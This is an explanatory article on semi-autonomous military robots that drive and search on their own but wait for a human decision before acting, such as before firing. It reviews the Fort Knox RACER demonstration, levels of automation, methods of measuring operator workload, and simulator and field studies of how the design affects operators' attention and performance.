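# Military robots that act alone until they need a human decision, and what this does to operator workload

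## How does a robot that stops and asks work, and what is operator workload?

Partly autonomous military robots are ground vehicles, aircraft and boats that carry out long stretches of a mission without a person at the controls, but wait for a person's decision before taking certain actions. A decision point is where in the mission the robot stops or waits. The decision is often whether to fire, but an unarmed supply vehicle can also drive itself along a track until it reaches a flooded ford, then wait for someone to decide whether it should cross or turn back.

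Armed forces have a practical reason to want robots that stop and ask. Driving a robot by remote control takes up a person's whole attention. A robot that needs a person only at decision points should take up less, so the operator could also attend to a second robot or to the rest of a soldier's job. But answering requests is also work, and so is keeping track of what the robots are doing between requests. Whether the arrangement helps therefore depends on operator workload, which is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to what that person can give.

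### The Fort Knox demonstration

On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles searched for targets on the St. Vith range at Fort Knox, a US Army base in Kentucky, while about two dozen military and government visitors watched. The vehicles came out of RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), an off-road driving programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Eric Pilgrim described the event in an article for the Army on 22 October, and OKdiario's Spanish news report *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* retells that article step by step.

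The exercise began with a simulated threat warning based on satellite images. In response, a human operator assigned the mission to the robots. This took little manual work. The operator sets a route by marking a grid over a corridor the vehicles can get through, and the vehicles then use their own sensors to assess the terrain.

One vehicle then drove itself up a track with a drone in a closed box on its back, while the other three held back. Halfway up a hill, its software picked out a possible target, and the vehicle stopped to wait for orders. According to Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, a person receives every detection as a cropped image of what the robot has seen and decides what to do. One option is to launch an explosive drone at the target, according to Campbell and Slayton (2026) in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*.

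While the lead vehicle waited, two others drove up to cover it. Gregory described all the movement as autonomous, which leaves it unclear whether the operator or the software sent them forward. Then a simulated rocket struck a target on a nearby hill, about 300 yards (275 metres) away. A person had to approve that shot first. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Gregory as saying that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." The last vehicle came up as the lead vehicle crossed the crest.

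The demonstration provides little evidence about workload. OKdiario points out that the Army has published no hits, misses or response times, so outsiders cannot tell how long the operator looked at the cropped image or how many false detections accompanied the real one. The number of operators is also unclear. According to a photo caption in Campbell and Slayton, one operator supervised four vehicles, but OKdiario describes more than one operator following the vehicles' movements and communications from a room. One person supervising four robots would be a very different result from several people sharing the job. The Army and DARPA held the demonstration because US European Command wanted to know whether such vehicles could work ahead of American troops, and DARPA plans another test in December to collect soldiers' opinions.

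RACER is mainly about driving. DARPA began it in 2021 to produce software that would let any vehicle with the right sensors cross rough country without GPS or a mapped route, according to *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026). DARPA (2024) lists field experiments roughly every six months from March 2022, at Fort Irwin and Camp Roberts in California. By January 2026 the agency had run the eighth and last experiment and described the programme as near its end, though the Fort Knox vehicles still carried the RACER name nine months later.

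Soldiers had already used the software in two other settings. In October 2025, Army engineers paired a RACER vehicle with a rocket-projected line charge that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise. DARPA's account of the reconnaissance, headed "No Babysitter Needed", includes praise from a sergeant but no workload figures.

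### Remote control, supervision and the loop

Teleoperation is continuous remote control. The operator steers, brakes and aims using video from the vehicle, with a narrower view than a driver would have and usually some delay. If the operator looks away for ten seconds, the vehicle effectively has no driver for that time. The U.S. Army's earlier robotic combat vehicles were closer to teleoperation. The Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* describes tests in which soldiers inside a control vehicle ran armed robots, built on the old M113 personnel carrier, from up to 2,000 metres away. They had trouble reaching that distance in dense forest.

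In supervisory control, a person sets goals and sometimes steps in while a machine carries out the task. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to establish the idea. His *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992) divides the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. At Fort Knox, the operator planned by choosing the area, instructed by marking the grid, monitored from the control room, and intervened by answering the request. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* describes a similar case from engineer training at Fort Hood, Texas, where one combat engineer operated a RACER vehicle and a second driverless vehicle that lays down obscuring smoke. He gave the vehicles a GPS location and they found their own way there.

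Sheridan's list is useful because it shows that monitoring replaces steering as the operator's work. Monitoring involves almost no visible behavior, so a person following four vehicles closely and a person who isn't paying attention can both sit still in front of the screen.

Two further terms describe the person's power over an action. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot take the action until a person approves it, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch did much to spread these terms in its report *Losing Humanity* (2012), which applied them to whole weapons. They work better when applied to single actions. The Fort Knox vehicles had a human on the loop for driving and in the loop for firing, so neither term alone would describe the whole robot.

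Cockpit researchers have a similar pair of terms. Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who studied airline automation, wrote in the 1990s about management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and takes it only after approval, and management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects. In the version relevant to weapons and fast-moving aircraft, the person must object within a set time.

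The two differ in what happens when the operator doesn't answer, for example because they are busy with another robot or the radio has dropped out. Under consent, the robot doesn't take the action and the mission stalls, whereas under exception the action goes ahead.

Management by exception, in which the robot proceeds unless the operator objects, reduces workload largely by letting proposals through unexamined. The operator responds only when something is wrong, but has to examine a proposal to know whether to object, and examining it is most of the work. If the operator examines every proposal properly, management by exception takes nearly as much effort as management by consent, in which the robot waits for approval. It saves only a button press and some waiting. Letting a proposal through unexamined may be sensible for a change of altitude. For an attack, the operator must also consider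 the rules on the use of force and what counts as real approval.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and William Verplank put these arrangements on one scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on underwater robots. Later writers have reworded the scale several times. The version below follows *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens.

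| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Takes every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or ignores it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action, waits a limited time, then carries it out | May veto within that time |
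| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for a report | May or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Level 5 is management by consent, with a human in the loop. Level 6 is management by exception, with a human on the loop who has a limited time to veto the action. If the operator doesn't respond, the machine holds off at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, a difference the numbering doesn't show. At level 4, the person still has to carry out the action, perhaps by driving the vehicle into position and aiming. At level 5, a single approval sets the machine going, so the decision takes far less labour and arguably less thought.

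At level 7, the person can react to the action but can't prevent it. That sounds extreme for a weapon, but it is ordinary for driving. For example, a RACER vehicle swerves around a boulder without a person approving it first.

A single number on the scale cannot describe a machine that does several different things, so Parasuraman and his colleagues split the work into four functions and gave each its own level. Information acquisition is sensing, which includes where the robot goes, where its cameras point and what it records. Information analysis is interpreting the recordings, for example as "possible vehicle, 300 yards". Decision selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is doing it.

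On this scheme, the Fort Knox vehicles had high automation of acquisition and analysis, low automation of the decision to attack, and high automation again once a person had approved. The exact level of automation for the decision is hard to determine. If the software proposed an attack and the operator approved it, the level was 5. Gregory's remark that the operator has full control over what to do with the robots' detections fits a lower level, at which the machine supplies an image and the person works out the response. The difference affects workload because approving a finished plan is quicker than making one from a cropped image.

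When analysis is highly automated, the operator receives an image only if the software detects something. If the software misses something, the operator gets no image and has no decision to make. The operator therefore has complete authority over the cases the software picks out but very little over the rest, unless they also watch the raw video, which brings back the work the automation was meant to save.

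Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed judging each design by the operator's situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill as well as by workload, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Where errors would be serious, they advised against high automation of the decision itself. Others have doubted that levels of automation help at all. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop debating levels because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how the person and computer work together. This is a good reason to avoid giving a whole robot a single level, but the scale is still useful for describing one function at one moment. The line between levels 5 and 6 is hard to state as clearly in any other way.

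### What "gradually increasing autonomy" can mean

When people say military robots are gradually becoming more autonomous, they may mean any of three changes, each of which affects the operator differently.

A new generation of robots may need less help than the last. The RACER vehicles on their hill, for example, needed less than the Army's robots at the end of a 2,000-metre control link. Shephard's *DARPA RACER robotic vehicle programme approaches its second phase* reported that DARPA would use that phase to test the software over longer courses with fewer human interventions. Engineers usually measure such progress in kilometres per intervention. This is a useful measure of driving, but it does not measure how hard each intervention is, and the interventions still needed as software improves will tend to be the difficult ones.

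Designers may also automate a single robot's functions in stages, usually driving first, then search, then detection, while leaving the decision to attack with a person. This changes the kind of work more than the amount. An operator who used to steer now judges pictures. Steering is continuous and tiring, but a driver notices a mistake at once, whereas a wrong judgement about a picture may never be discovered.

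Autonomy can also change within a single mission, with the same function passing between machine and person as events unfold. The lead vehicle at Fort Knox drove itself, stopped when it detected something, and moved on after the operator had dealt with the detection. More elaborate designs, known as adaptive automation, raise the level of automation when the operator is overloaded and lower it when the operator has time to spare. Autonomy that varies within a mission makes the operator's work uneven, with long quiet spells followed by decisions whose timing depends on the terrain or the enemy.

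Increasing autonomy could reduce workload by one measure but not by another. Better software may well lead to fewer stops per kilometre but make each stop more taxing, because the operator has to make a judgement instead of driving.

### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the relation between the demands of a task and the capacity of the person doing it. The same task load, such as four robots and ten requests an hour, may be a light workload for a rested specialist in a quiet room but an overwhelming one for a tired soldier in a moving vehicle who is also listening to two radio nets. Researchers assess workload in four main ways.

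The simplest measure of workload is the share of time the operator is busy. This is the time the operator spends doing something for the robots, recorded by an observer or a computer log, divided by the length of the mission. For example, if an operator answers 12 image requests at 25 seconds each and spends 60 seconds setting routes during a ten-minute mission, the operator is busy for 360 of 600 seconds, or 60 per cent. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had operators redirect simulated missiles in flight for *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), and found that performance dropped when the share went above about 70 per cent, so 60 per cent looks comfortable.

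An operator's average workload over ten minutes may not show when the operator has too much to do. If four of the 12 requests arrive within the same minute, the operator has 100 seconds of work to do in 60 seconds, and some robot has to wait. A log of clicks and key presses also leaves out the time an operator spends thinking or watching, which is most of the job in supervisory control.

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means a heavier load. Many researchers take the simple average of the six ratings. If an operator gives 70, 10, 80, 40, 65 and 50, in that order, the ratings sum to 315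 and the average is 52.5.

In Hart and Staveland's original procedure, the operator also compares all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is chosen. If the operator chooses time pressure five times, mental demand four, effort three, performance two, frustration once and physical demand never, the weighted score is (5 × 80 + 4 × 70 + 3 × 65 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 50 + 0 × 10) ÷ 15 = 67. The unweighted score for the same mission is 52.5. It is lower because it gives the 10 for physical demand the same weight as the other ratings, although an operator at a screen hardly moves. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check which version each used.

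Neither number has a natural threshold that marks dangerous workload. Rebecca Grier collected more than a thousand published scores in *How High Is High?* (2015) and found that the middle half lay between roughly 37 and 60. A score of 52.5 is therefore unremarkable, but one can conclude little else from it alone. The index is more useful for comparing the same people on the same mission with and without the decision points.

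A third approach measures how much attention the operator has left over. The experimenter adds a small second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and tells the operator to put the robots first. Slow or missed button presses suggest that the robots are taking up most of the operator's attention. In military experiments the second task is often a realistic one, like answering radio calls for a particular call sign. The method depends on the operator following the instruction to put the robots first, and the second task adds to the workload being measured.

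Bodily signals can measure workload without questioning or interrupting the operator. With mental effort, pupils widen, the small variations between heartbeats tend to shrink, and electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in brain rhythms. The readings are continuous, which makes them attractive for adaptive automation, but they also respond to other things. Pupils react far more strongly to light than to thought, and the heart rate of someone wearing body armour in a hot, bouncing vehicle is a poor measure of the effort that image requests demand.

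### Why the measures disagree

These four methods often give different answers. For *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Gerald Matthews and colleagues tested 150 people on a simulated mission with an unmanned ground vehicle, recording ratings and heart, brain and eye measures together. Many of the measures changed when the experimenters made the task harder, but the correlations between them were small, so a person who stood out on one measure did not reliably stand out on another.

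Workload ratings and performance can diverge partly because people regulate their own effort. An operator who faces more requests may try harder and keep up, so performance stays level while the ratings climb. Another may lower their standard, glance at each image instead of studying it, and report feeling fine. Yei-Yu Yeh and Wickens described another cause in *Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (1988). Ratings depend heavily on how many things a person has to do at once, whereas performance suffers most when two tasks compete for the same mental resources, such as when both require looking. Splitting a job into several easy parts can therefore raise the rating without harming the result.

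A trial of a robot that stops and asks shows only that operators felt less loaded if all it reports is a fall in NASA-TLX scores. That feeling matters because people who feel overloaded will switch a system off. Researchers would also need to give operators a second task to find out whether they had attention to spare for another robot, and count errors to find out whether they judged the images as well as before.

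### Too little work

Low workload is the aim only up to a point. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He gave people the very simple task of watching a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps and spotting the occasional double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they got clearly worse at detecting the double steps after the first half hour.

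Researchers still disagree about the cause. Mark Young and Neville Stanton, who studied drivers in a simulator with varying amounts of automation, proposed in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002) that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low, leaving less attention for a sudden request than a busier person would have. Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue nearly the opposite in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They conclude that sustained watching wears people out, because people who have watched a quiet display for a long time rate their workload as high. If the first account is right, operators need more to do, whereas the second implies they need relief from watching. Both give reason for concern about an operator who waits forty minutes for one cropped image and then has to decide quickly and correctly whether it shows an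 enemy.

### Situation awareness

Spare attention is of little use to an operator without situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) treats these as three levels, each building on the one before. At Fort Knox, an operator at the first level would know that the lead vehicle has stopped halfway up the hill. At the second, the operator would understand that it has stopped for a possible target and not a fallen tree. At the third, the operator would expect the two vehicles moving up behind it to cross its line of fire soon.

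In Endsley's own test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and questions the operator. The experimenter may ask, for example, where each vehicle is, which of them is waiting for an answer and which will reach the road first, and then compares the replies with the true state of the simulation. Critics object that the freeze interrupts the task and that blank screens make the test one of memory, when a competent operator may rightly look up some facts on the display instead of memorizing them. Francis Durso and colleagues responded with the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the screens on and the mission running, and times the replies. A quick correct reply suggests that the operator knew the fact or knew exactly where to find it. But an operator may also reply slowly because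 they are busy, so the test partly measures workload again.

Experimenters in the field cannot easily freeze a real vehicle, so they often ask operators to rate their own awareness instead. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, and an operator who has missed a second enemy vehicle may still rate their picture of the situation as perfectly clear.

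## Does letting the robot act until it must ask lower workload in experiments?

In simulators, people usually report less workload when a robot drives itself and stops when it needs a decision than when they steer it themselves. However, a recent comparison with real robots found almost no difference in overall workload. People also do not always perform better when the robot drives itself. In one Army experiment, operators of a self-driving robot tended to overlook targets that people steering the same robot noticed.

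### A gunner who also runs a robot

In the early 2000s the U.S. Army was planning the Future Combat Systems, a family of light vehicles with small crews and robots to scout for them. Each tank platoon would have an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle but no dedicated operator, so one of the three soldiers in a crewed vehicle would have to run it on top of their own work. In Mitchell's 2005 computer model of the crew, the gunner was overloaded least often but still sometimes stopped looking for targets to deal with the robot.

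Joyner (2006) tested the arrangement on 20 university students in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload When Gunnery And Robotic Control*. The experiment was one of four in simulated crew stations that the Army Research Laboratory supported. Each student had one screen for the gun and another for the robot. As their own vehicle travelled along a 4.3-kilometre route, they searched for 20 targets, half enemy and half neutral, and fired at the enemy ones. About every 33 seconds, a synthetic voice asked them a question, such as whether a call sign was one of theirs. Each run lasted about 15 minutes.

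The students did this under four conditions. In one, they had no robot. In another, the robot drove a fixed route without stopping, and they only watched its video and reported what they saw. In the semi-autonomous condition, the robot drove itself but stopped at set points to scan the area, and its software picked out possible targets. The students then examined the still images, marked any enemy on a map and sent a report. In the teleoperation condition, they drove the robot with a joystick and looked for targets without the software's help.

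| Condition | NASA-TLX workload | Targets the gunner found, of 20 | Radio questions answered correctly | Human targets found with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnery only | 22.35 | 13.60 | 92.5% | no robot |
| Watching a robot that never stops | 29.05 | 12.20 | 92.1% | 63.0% |
| Semi-autonomous robot that stops | 35.50 | 9.98 | 85.5% | 52.2% |
| Teleoperated robot | 43.02 | 9.33 | 85.9% | 62.0% |

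Students reported a lower workload with the semi-autonomous robot. They rated it 7.5 points less demanding than the teleoperated one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

In the gunnery task, however, students with the semi-autonomous robot found less than one extra target, and they answered the radio no better. Either they had little attention to spare or they didn't use it for their other tasks. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe the published version of this experiment more favourably. They say semi-autonomy let operators concentrate on the complex tasks and monitor the robot, stepping in when necessary. That fairly describes the students whose robot never stopped, who found 12.20 targets, but students whose robot stopped and asked did little better at gunnery than those who had to drive theirs.

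### What reversed when the operator had other jobs

Army researchers have summed up the series by saying that semi-autonomy helps people who have only the robot to run, but does worse than teleoperation when they also have a gun and a radio. That reversal was in how many targets people found with the robot. Workload did not reverse, because students with all three jobs still found teleoperation the most demanding.

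The evidence on operators who have only robots to run comes from *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions* (Chen, Durlach and colleagues, 2008). Participants searched along a route using a semi-autonomous ground vehicle, a semi-autonomous aircraft or a teleoperated ground vehicle, and then all three together. Participants found the fewest targets when teleoperating, probably because driving took up so much of their attention. With all three vehicles, they found no more targets than with one semi-autonomous vehicle and were less likely to finish in time.

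Joyner's students, who also had the gunnery, showed the opposite pattern, but this reversal is less certain than the summary implies. Joyner also had each student run the robot once without the gunnery, half of them in each mode. They found 80.1 per cent of the targets with the semi-autonomous robot and 81.9 per cent by teleoperation, so semi-autonomy had no advantage in her experiment even without the gunnery. Adding the gunnery cut the rates to 67.5 and 74.2 per cent, and only the drop for the semi-autonomous robot was statistically significant. Each comparison involved at most ten people. The reversal appears only when Joyner's results are compared with those of Chen, Durlach and colleagues, who used a different task.

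Even the advantage of teleoperation during gunnery is uncertain. One of Joyner's analyses gives p = 0.072 and another gives p = 0.019, so only the second is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The students found fewer targets with the semi-autonomous robot than by teleoperation, mainly along the route between the areas where the robot stopped to scan. Along that route, they found 34.5 per cent of the targets with the semi-autonomous robot and 51.9 per cent by teleoperation. In the scanning areas, the rates were 61.0 and 68.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Joyner concluded that students had come to rely on the software. They paid little attention to the video while the robot was moving and waited for the sound that announced a detection. A person who is steering has to watch the road, and so sees some of the targets beside it.

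This explanation is plausible, though the statistics behind it are weaker than the thesis suggests. Joyner reports the difference along the route as significant (p = 0.022), but the reported average difference and standard error imply a p of about 0.08. Better support comes from the students who only watched a robot that never stopped. That robot also drove itself, yet they found 63 per cent of the human targets, as many as the teleoperators did. The promise of an alert may therefore have made people look away, since self-driving alone doesn't seem to have done so. The comparison is flawed, however, because the watchers detected no vehicles at all and Joyner had to leave vehicles out of it.

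A later experiment in the series supports the same conclusion. The researchers cued the gunner to the direction of likely targets, which should have freed some attention for the robot. People who were teleoperating did better at the robot task with the cues, but people with a semi-autonomous robot did not. If they had missed targets along the route only because they were overloaded, making the gunnery easier should have helped them too.

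### A larger test with lighter extra tasks

Chen, Drexler and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, ran a similar comparison in 2008 with 64 students, some of them from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. One group worked only with the robot. The other groups also had to reset gauges when a needle strayed out of range, respond to call signs, or both. Everyone completed four missions of up to 20 minutes. In two, the robot followed a planned path and paused at four checkpoints, and in the other two the participant drove it.

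Participants again reported a significantly higher workload when driving, and they answered questions about the situation less accurately. At the checkpoints, they identified between 76 and 98 per cent of the targets in every condition, and neither way of controlling the robot was reliably better. The extra tasks did not produce the reversal, possibly because the gauge and call-sign tasks were much lighter work than gunnery, which requires a person to search a second scene while the robot searches the first.

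People who described themselves as good at focusing and switching their attention detected more threats along the route when they drove the robot, while those who described themselves as poor at it detected more when the robot drove itself. An average over both groups could therefore hide a benefit for some operators and a harm for others. Two small experiments can also disagree just because their participants differed.

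### Simulated aircraft

A stop-and-ask robot combines two functions: moving by itself and calling for a person. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang tested these separately in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005). Thirty-six licensed pilots flew one or two simulated drones while following a route, searching for targets on the ground and watching the aircraft's systems for faults. Some flew without help, some had an autopilot, and some had a sound that warned them of faults.

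The warning sound helped pilots notice faults and complete the route, but only the autopilot also helped them find targets. The researchers concluded that automation had lowered workload by keeping the tasks from interfering with each other. This is a better result for self-driving than Joyner's, possibly because the designs differed. Dixon's autopilot took over a whole task and required nothing from the pilot. His pilots also had no software looking for targets, so they had no reason to stop looking themselves.

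In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper varied how much control the operator had. Twelve people each controlled one, two and four simulated aircraft that were searching for targets. They worked manually, under management by consent and under management by exception. The computer's proposals were always right for half of the participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the other half. Nobody was told which group they were in.

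Management by consent, in which the computer waits for the operator's approval before acting, gave the best performance overall, ahead of manual control and management by exception. But how demanding each arrangement felt depended on the number of aircraft and on whether the computer made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting for approval is always less work.

### When stopping to ask makes decisions worse

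*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) summarises two experiments at the University of Central Florida that led to a different conclusion about consent. Both involved a ground robot moving through a town with civilians in it.

In one experiment, robots drove around a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. The job had three steps: noticing something important and stopping, identifying it, and choosing what to do under the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when soldiers may act). The first step was done correctly 37 per cent of the time under manual control, 67 per cent when everything was automated, and 58 per cent when the robot handled the stopping and the choice of action but left identification to the person. This shared arrangement was better than manual control or full automation for making sense of what the robot had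 found, except when the operator's workload was high.

These results strongly support letting the robot decide when to stop. People who are busy driving are bad at noticing the unexpected, and even imperfect software did better. The exception is just as important, because the person's contribution was least useful when they were busiest, which is when a labour-saving design is most needed.

The other experiment used a computer simulation in which pedestrians crossed the robot's path. The researchers compared full autonomy with management by exception and with management by consent, in which the robot always stopped before suggesting a response. The robot's choices were right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Operators working by exception chose the correct response more often than those working by consent, and did better overall than the robot alone.

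Barnes and colleagues attribute the poor result for consent to second-guessing. When the robot was usually right, operators who had to approve every suggestion changed too many good ones. They trusted consent more than full autonomy, although they performed worse with it.

It is not clear why consent worked better in Ruff's experiment and exception in the pedestrian experiment. The reliability of the software doesn't explain it, because Ruff's computer was right more often than the robot, which should have made letting it go ahead the safer choice. The tasks were also very different. Ruff and his colleagues measured how efficiently people searched with several aircraft, while the pedestrian experiment scored single choices by one robot. Until someone compares both arrangements on the same task, these results can't show which is better for a robot that finds a possible target. A higher score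 also wouldn't justify removing the requirement for approval of attacks, because that approval has a legal and moral purpose as well.

### A recent comparison with real robots

Most of these studies are more than ten years old, and robots and displays have improved since. *HORUS* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) compared two ways of operating a pair of small wheeled robots through a mixed-reality headset, which overlays computer images on the wearer's view of the room. Participants had to use the robots to find five printed markers in offices and laboratories along a corridor, then bring both robots back.

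Ten people used the full HORUS system. They placed goals on a miniature map, and the robots drove to them and waited for new commands. Participants could take over the steering in doorways and other awkward places. Another ten did all the driving themselves, using joysticks and a large camera view. The HORUS group took 8 minutes 42 seconds on average, and the joystick group took 11 minutes 17 seconds.

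The average NASA-TLX scores were 2.43 for HORUS and 2.48 for steering, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the HORUS group reported more mental demand (3.1 against 2.5), less frustration (1.6 against 2.5) and the same effort. One would expect this pattern if planning and monitoring had replaced steering, but with ten people in each group, it could be due to chance. Adekoya and colleagues report the difference in frustration as significant, though their published means and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.09.

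Although the totals were equal, the HORUS group, whose robots could drive themselves, worked about as hard as the other group for nearly a quarter less time. They also tended to send the robots to different places, whereas people who only steered often concentrated on one robot and then the other. People seem to have used the help to get more done rather than to reduce their effort, which would suit an army that wants faster reconnaissance but not one that wants a less tired operator.

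The comparison is hard to interpret because the HORUS group had 18 minutes of training while the other group had 7, and the groups used different displays. The miniature map may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of the self-driving. The software also counted the markers automatically, so neither group had to do the hard part of a military decision point, which is judging whether an image shows an enemy.

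### Which work disappears and which is added

A robot that drives itself removes the steady work of steering, braking and correcting, but the operator still has to watch its video and deal with its stops, images and reports. In Joyner's experiment, watching the video added 6.7 points to the workload of gunnery alone. Stops, images and reports added another 6.5, and driving the robot instead of letting it drive itself added a further 7.5. By these figures, a robot that stops and asks removes about a third of the workload that a teleoperated robot adds to the gunner's job. This estimate is rough because the conditions differed in more than one way.

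Some of the work at a decision point, such as judging and reporting a possible target, also exists when a person steers the robot. When the robot acts alone, the operator also has to watch it without controlling it, work out what has happened since they last looked, and deal with stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

An invented example shows how these add up. Suppose a route takes ten minutes to drive and has six real targets, each of which takes 40 seconds to judge and report. A person who steers the robot is busy for 840 seconds, 600 driving and 240 judging and reporting. With a robot that stops and asks, the same person spends 240 seconds on the targets, 10 seconds regaining context at each stop, and perhaps 200 seconds glancing at the video between stops, or 500 seconds in all. But if the software also stops for a dozen bushes and parked cars, and each takes 35 seconds to understand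 and dismiss, the total rises to 920 seconds. In this example, about ten false detections cancel out the time saved.

Counting seconds doesn't show that a stopped robot can often wait for an answer, while steering needs immediate attention. A gunner can finish with a target before looking at the robot's image, so the two tasks conflict less often even if the total amount of work is the same. The operator loses this choice of when to answer if the robot has stopped somewhere unsafe, such as an exposed hillside, or is holding up other vehicles.

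Workload also depends on which abilities the tasks require. In *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) used Wickens's multiple resource theory to review experiments on this subject. According to the theory, people have partly separate capacities for taking in information and for responding to it, and for seeing and hearing. Confirming an order aloud should therefore barely disturb someone watching a road, but reading a message will.

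The review applies this to robots by dividing the operator's load into perceptual demands, such as a poor or delayed picture, and response demands, such as having more robots to command. Automation mainly takes over actions, so Prewett and colleagues expect it to relieve response demands more than perceptual ones. When the problem is visual, they recommend better displays or cues through another sense, such as hearing. Joyner's results fit this well. With the semi-autonomous robot, the student no longer had to steer with a joystick but still had to watch the robot, which competed with the visual demands of the gunnery task.

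The review also shows that much of the research on workload measures performance instead. Of 14 studies that varied the video frame rate, 11 measured errors and efficiency but only two measured workload. A claim that a design "reduces workload" may therefore mean only that people performed better, not that they reported less effort.

The experiments suggest that having the robot stop and ask lowers workload when it can travel a long way between requests, its software raises few false alarms, and the operator's other work doesn't require looking at a second scene. The reduction is smaller when the stops come close together or when the operator is fighting. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006) describes an Army demonstration of armed reconnaissance robots in which one soldier could manage several vehicles in calm conditions but only one during an attack. The attack placed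 other demands on the soldier without changing the robots' ability to drive themselves.

### Students, simulators and short sessions

Most of the participants were students who had learned the task that day or a few days before. This could exaggerate the benefit of self-driving, because steering by video improves with practice and an experienced driver might gain less from handing it over. Dixon's pilots were trained to fly and still benefited from an autopilot, which suggests that the advantage doesn't vanish with experience, but they had not spent months flying those particular drones.

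Short sessions probably also favour the self-driving robot. Joyner's runs lasted 15 minutes, and those of Chen, Drexler and colleagues lasted at most 20. In the wartime radar research, Mackworth's watchers performed clearly worse after about half an hour. None of these robot experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to an operator who has watched a reliable robot all afternoon, which is a problem for anyone who depends on that operator to stay aware of the situation.

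Simulators leave out things that could change the result in either direction. The students were not under fire, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. Joyner's targets stood still and her robot screen was larger than the one she expected the Army's vehicles to have, both of which made the robot task easier. But a moving vehicle makes a joystick and a touch screen harder to use, which might increase the value of a robot that needs only an occasional press of a button. Military units have tried such robots in the field, but researchers have much less control there over who does what.

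## What have armed forces found in trials and in service?

One pilot can keep three or four drones in the air when little is happening, but the evidence that one pilot can do so in combat is much weaker. U.S. Army units have mostly needed one or two soldiers for each ground robot, and in one trial the Army had to add a control vehicle. Few accounts of these trials include a workload score, so the evidence is mostly crew sizes and what officers said afterwards.

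Crew sizes are still worth looking at, because a unit should eventually be able to run a robot with fewer people if the robot needs less attention. But a unit may keep two people on a robot for other reasons, such as weapons safety or prototypes that break down.

### One pilot, four Predators

The Predator was a drone that could watch the ground with a camera for more than 24 hours and, in later versions, fire missiles. A pilot flew it and a sensor operator aimed the camera. Demand grew faster than the supply of pilots. Between 2004 and 2009, the number of continuous patrols by Predators and the larger Reapers rose by 660 per cent, according to *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011). Multi-aircraft control was supposed to ease the shortage by giving one pilot up to four aircraft.

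In September 2005, testers had one pilot control two Predators, then four, over southern Nevada, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*, the commander of the wing responsible called the control system a "quantum leap". It entered service in March 2006, and a squadron used it on missions over Iraq while still training on it. By July, pilots had worked up to three aircraft and expected to reach four by January 2007, according to Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*.

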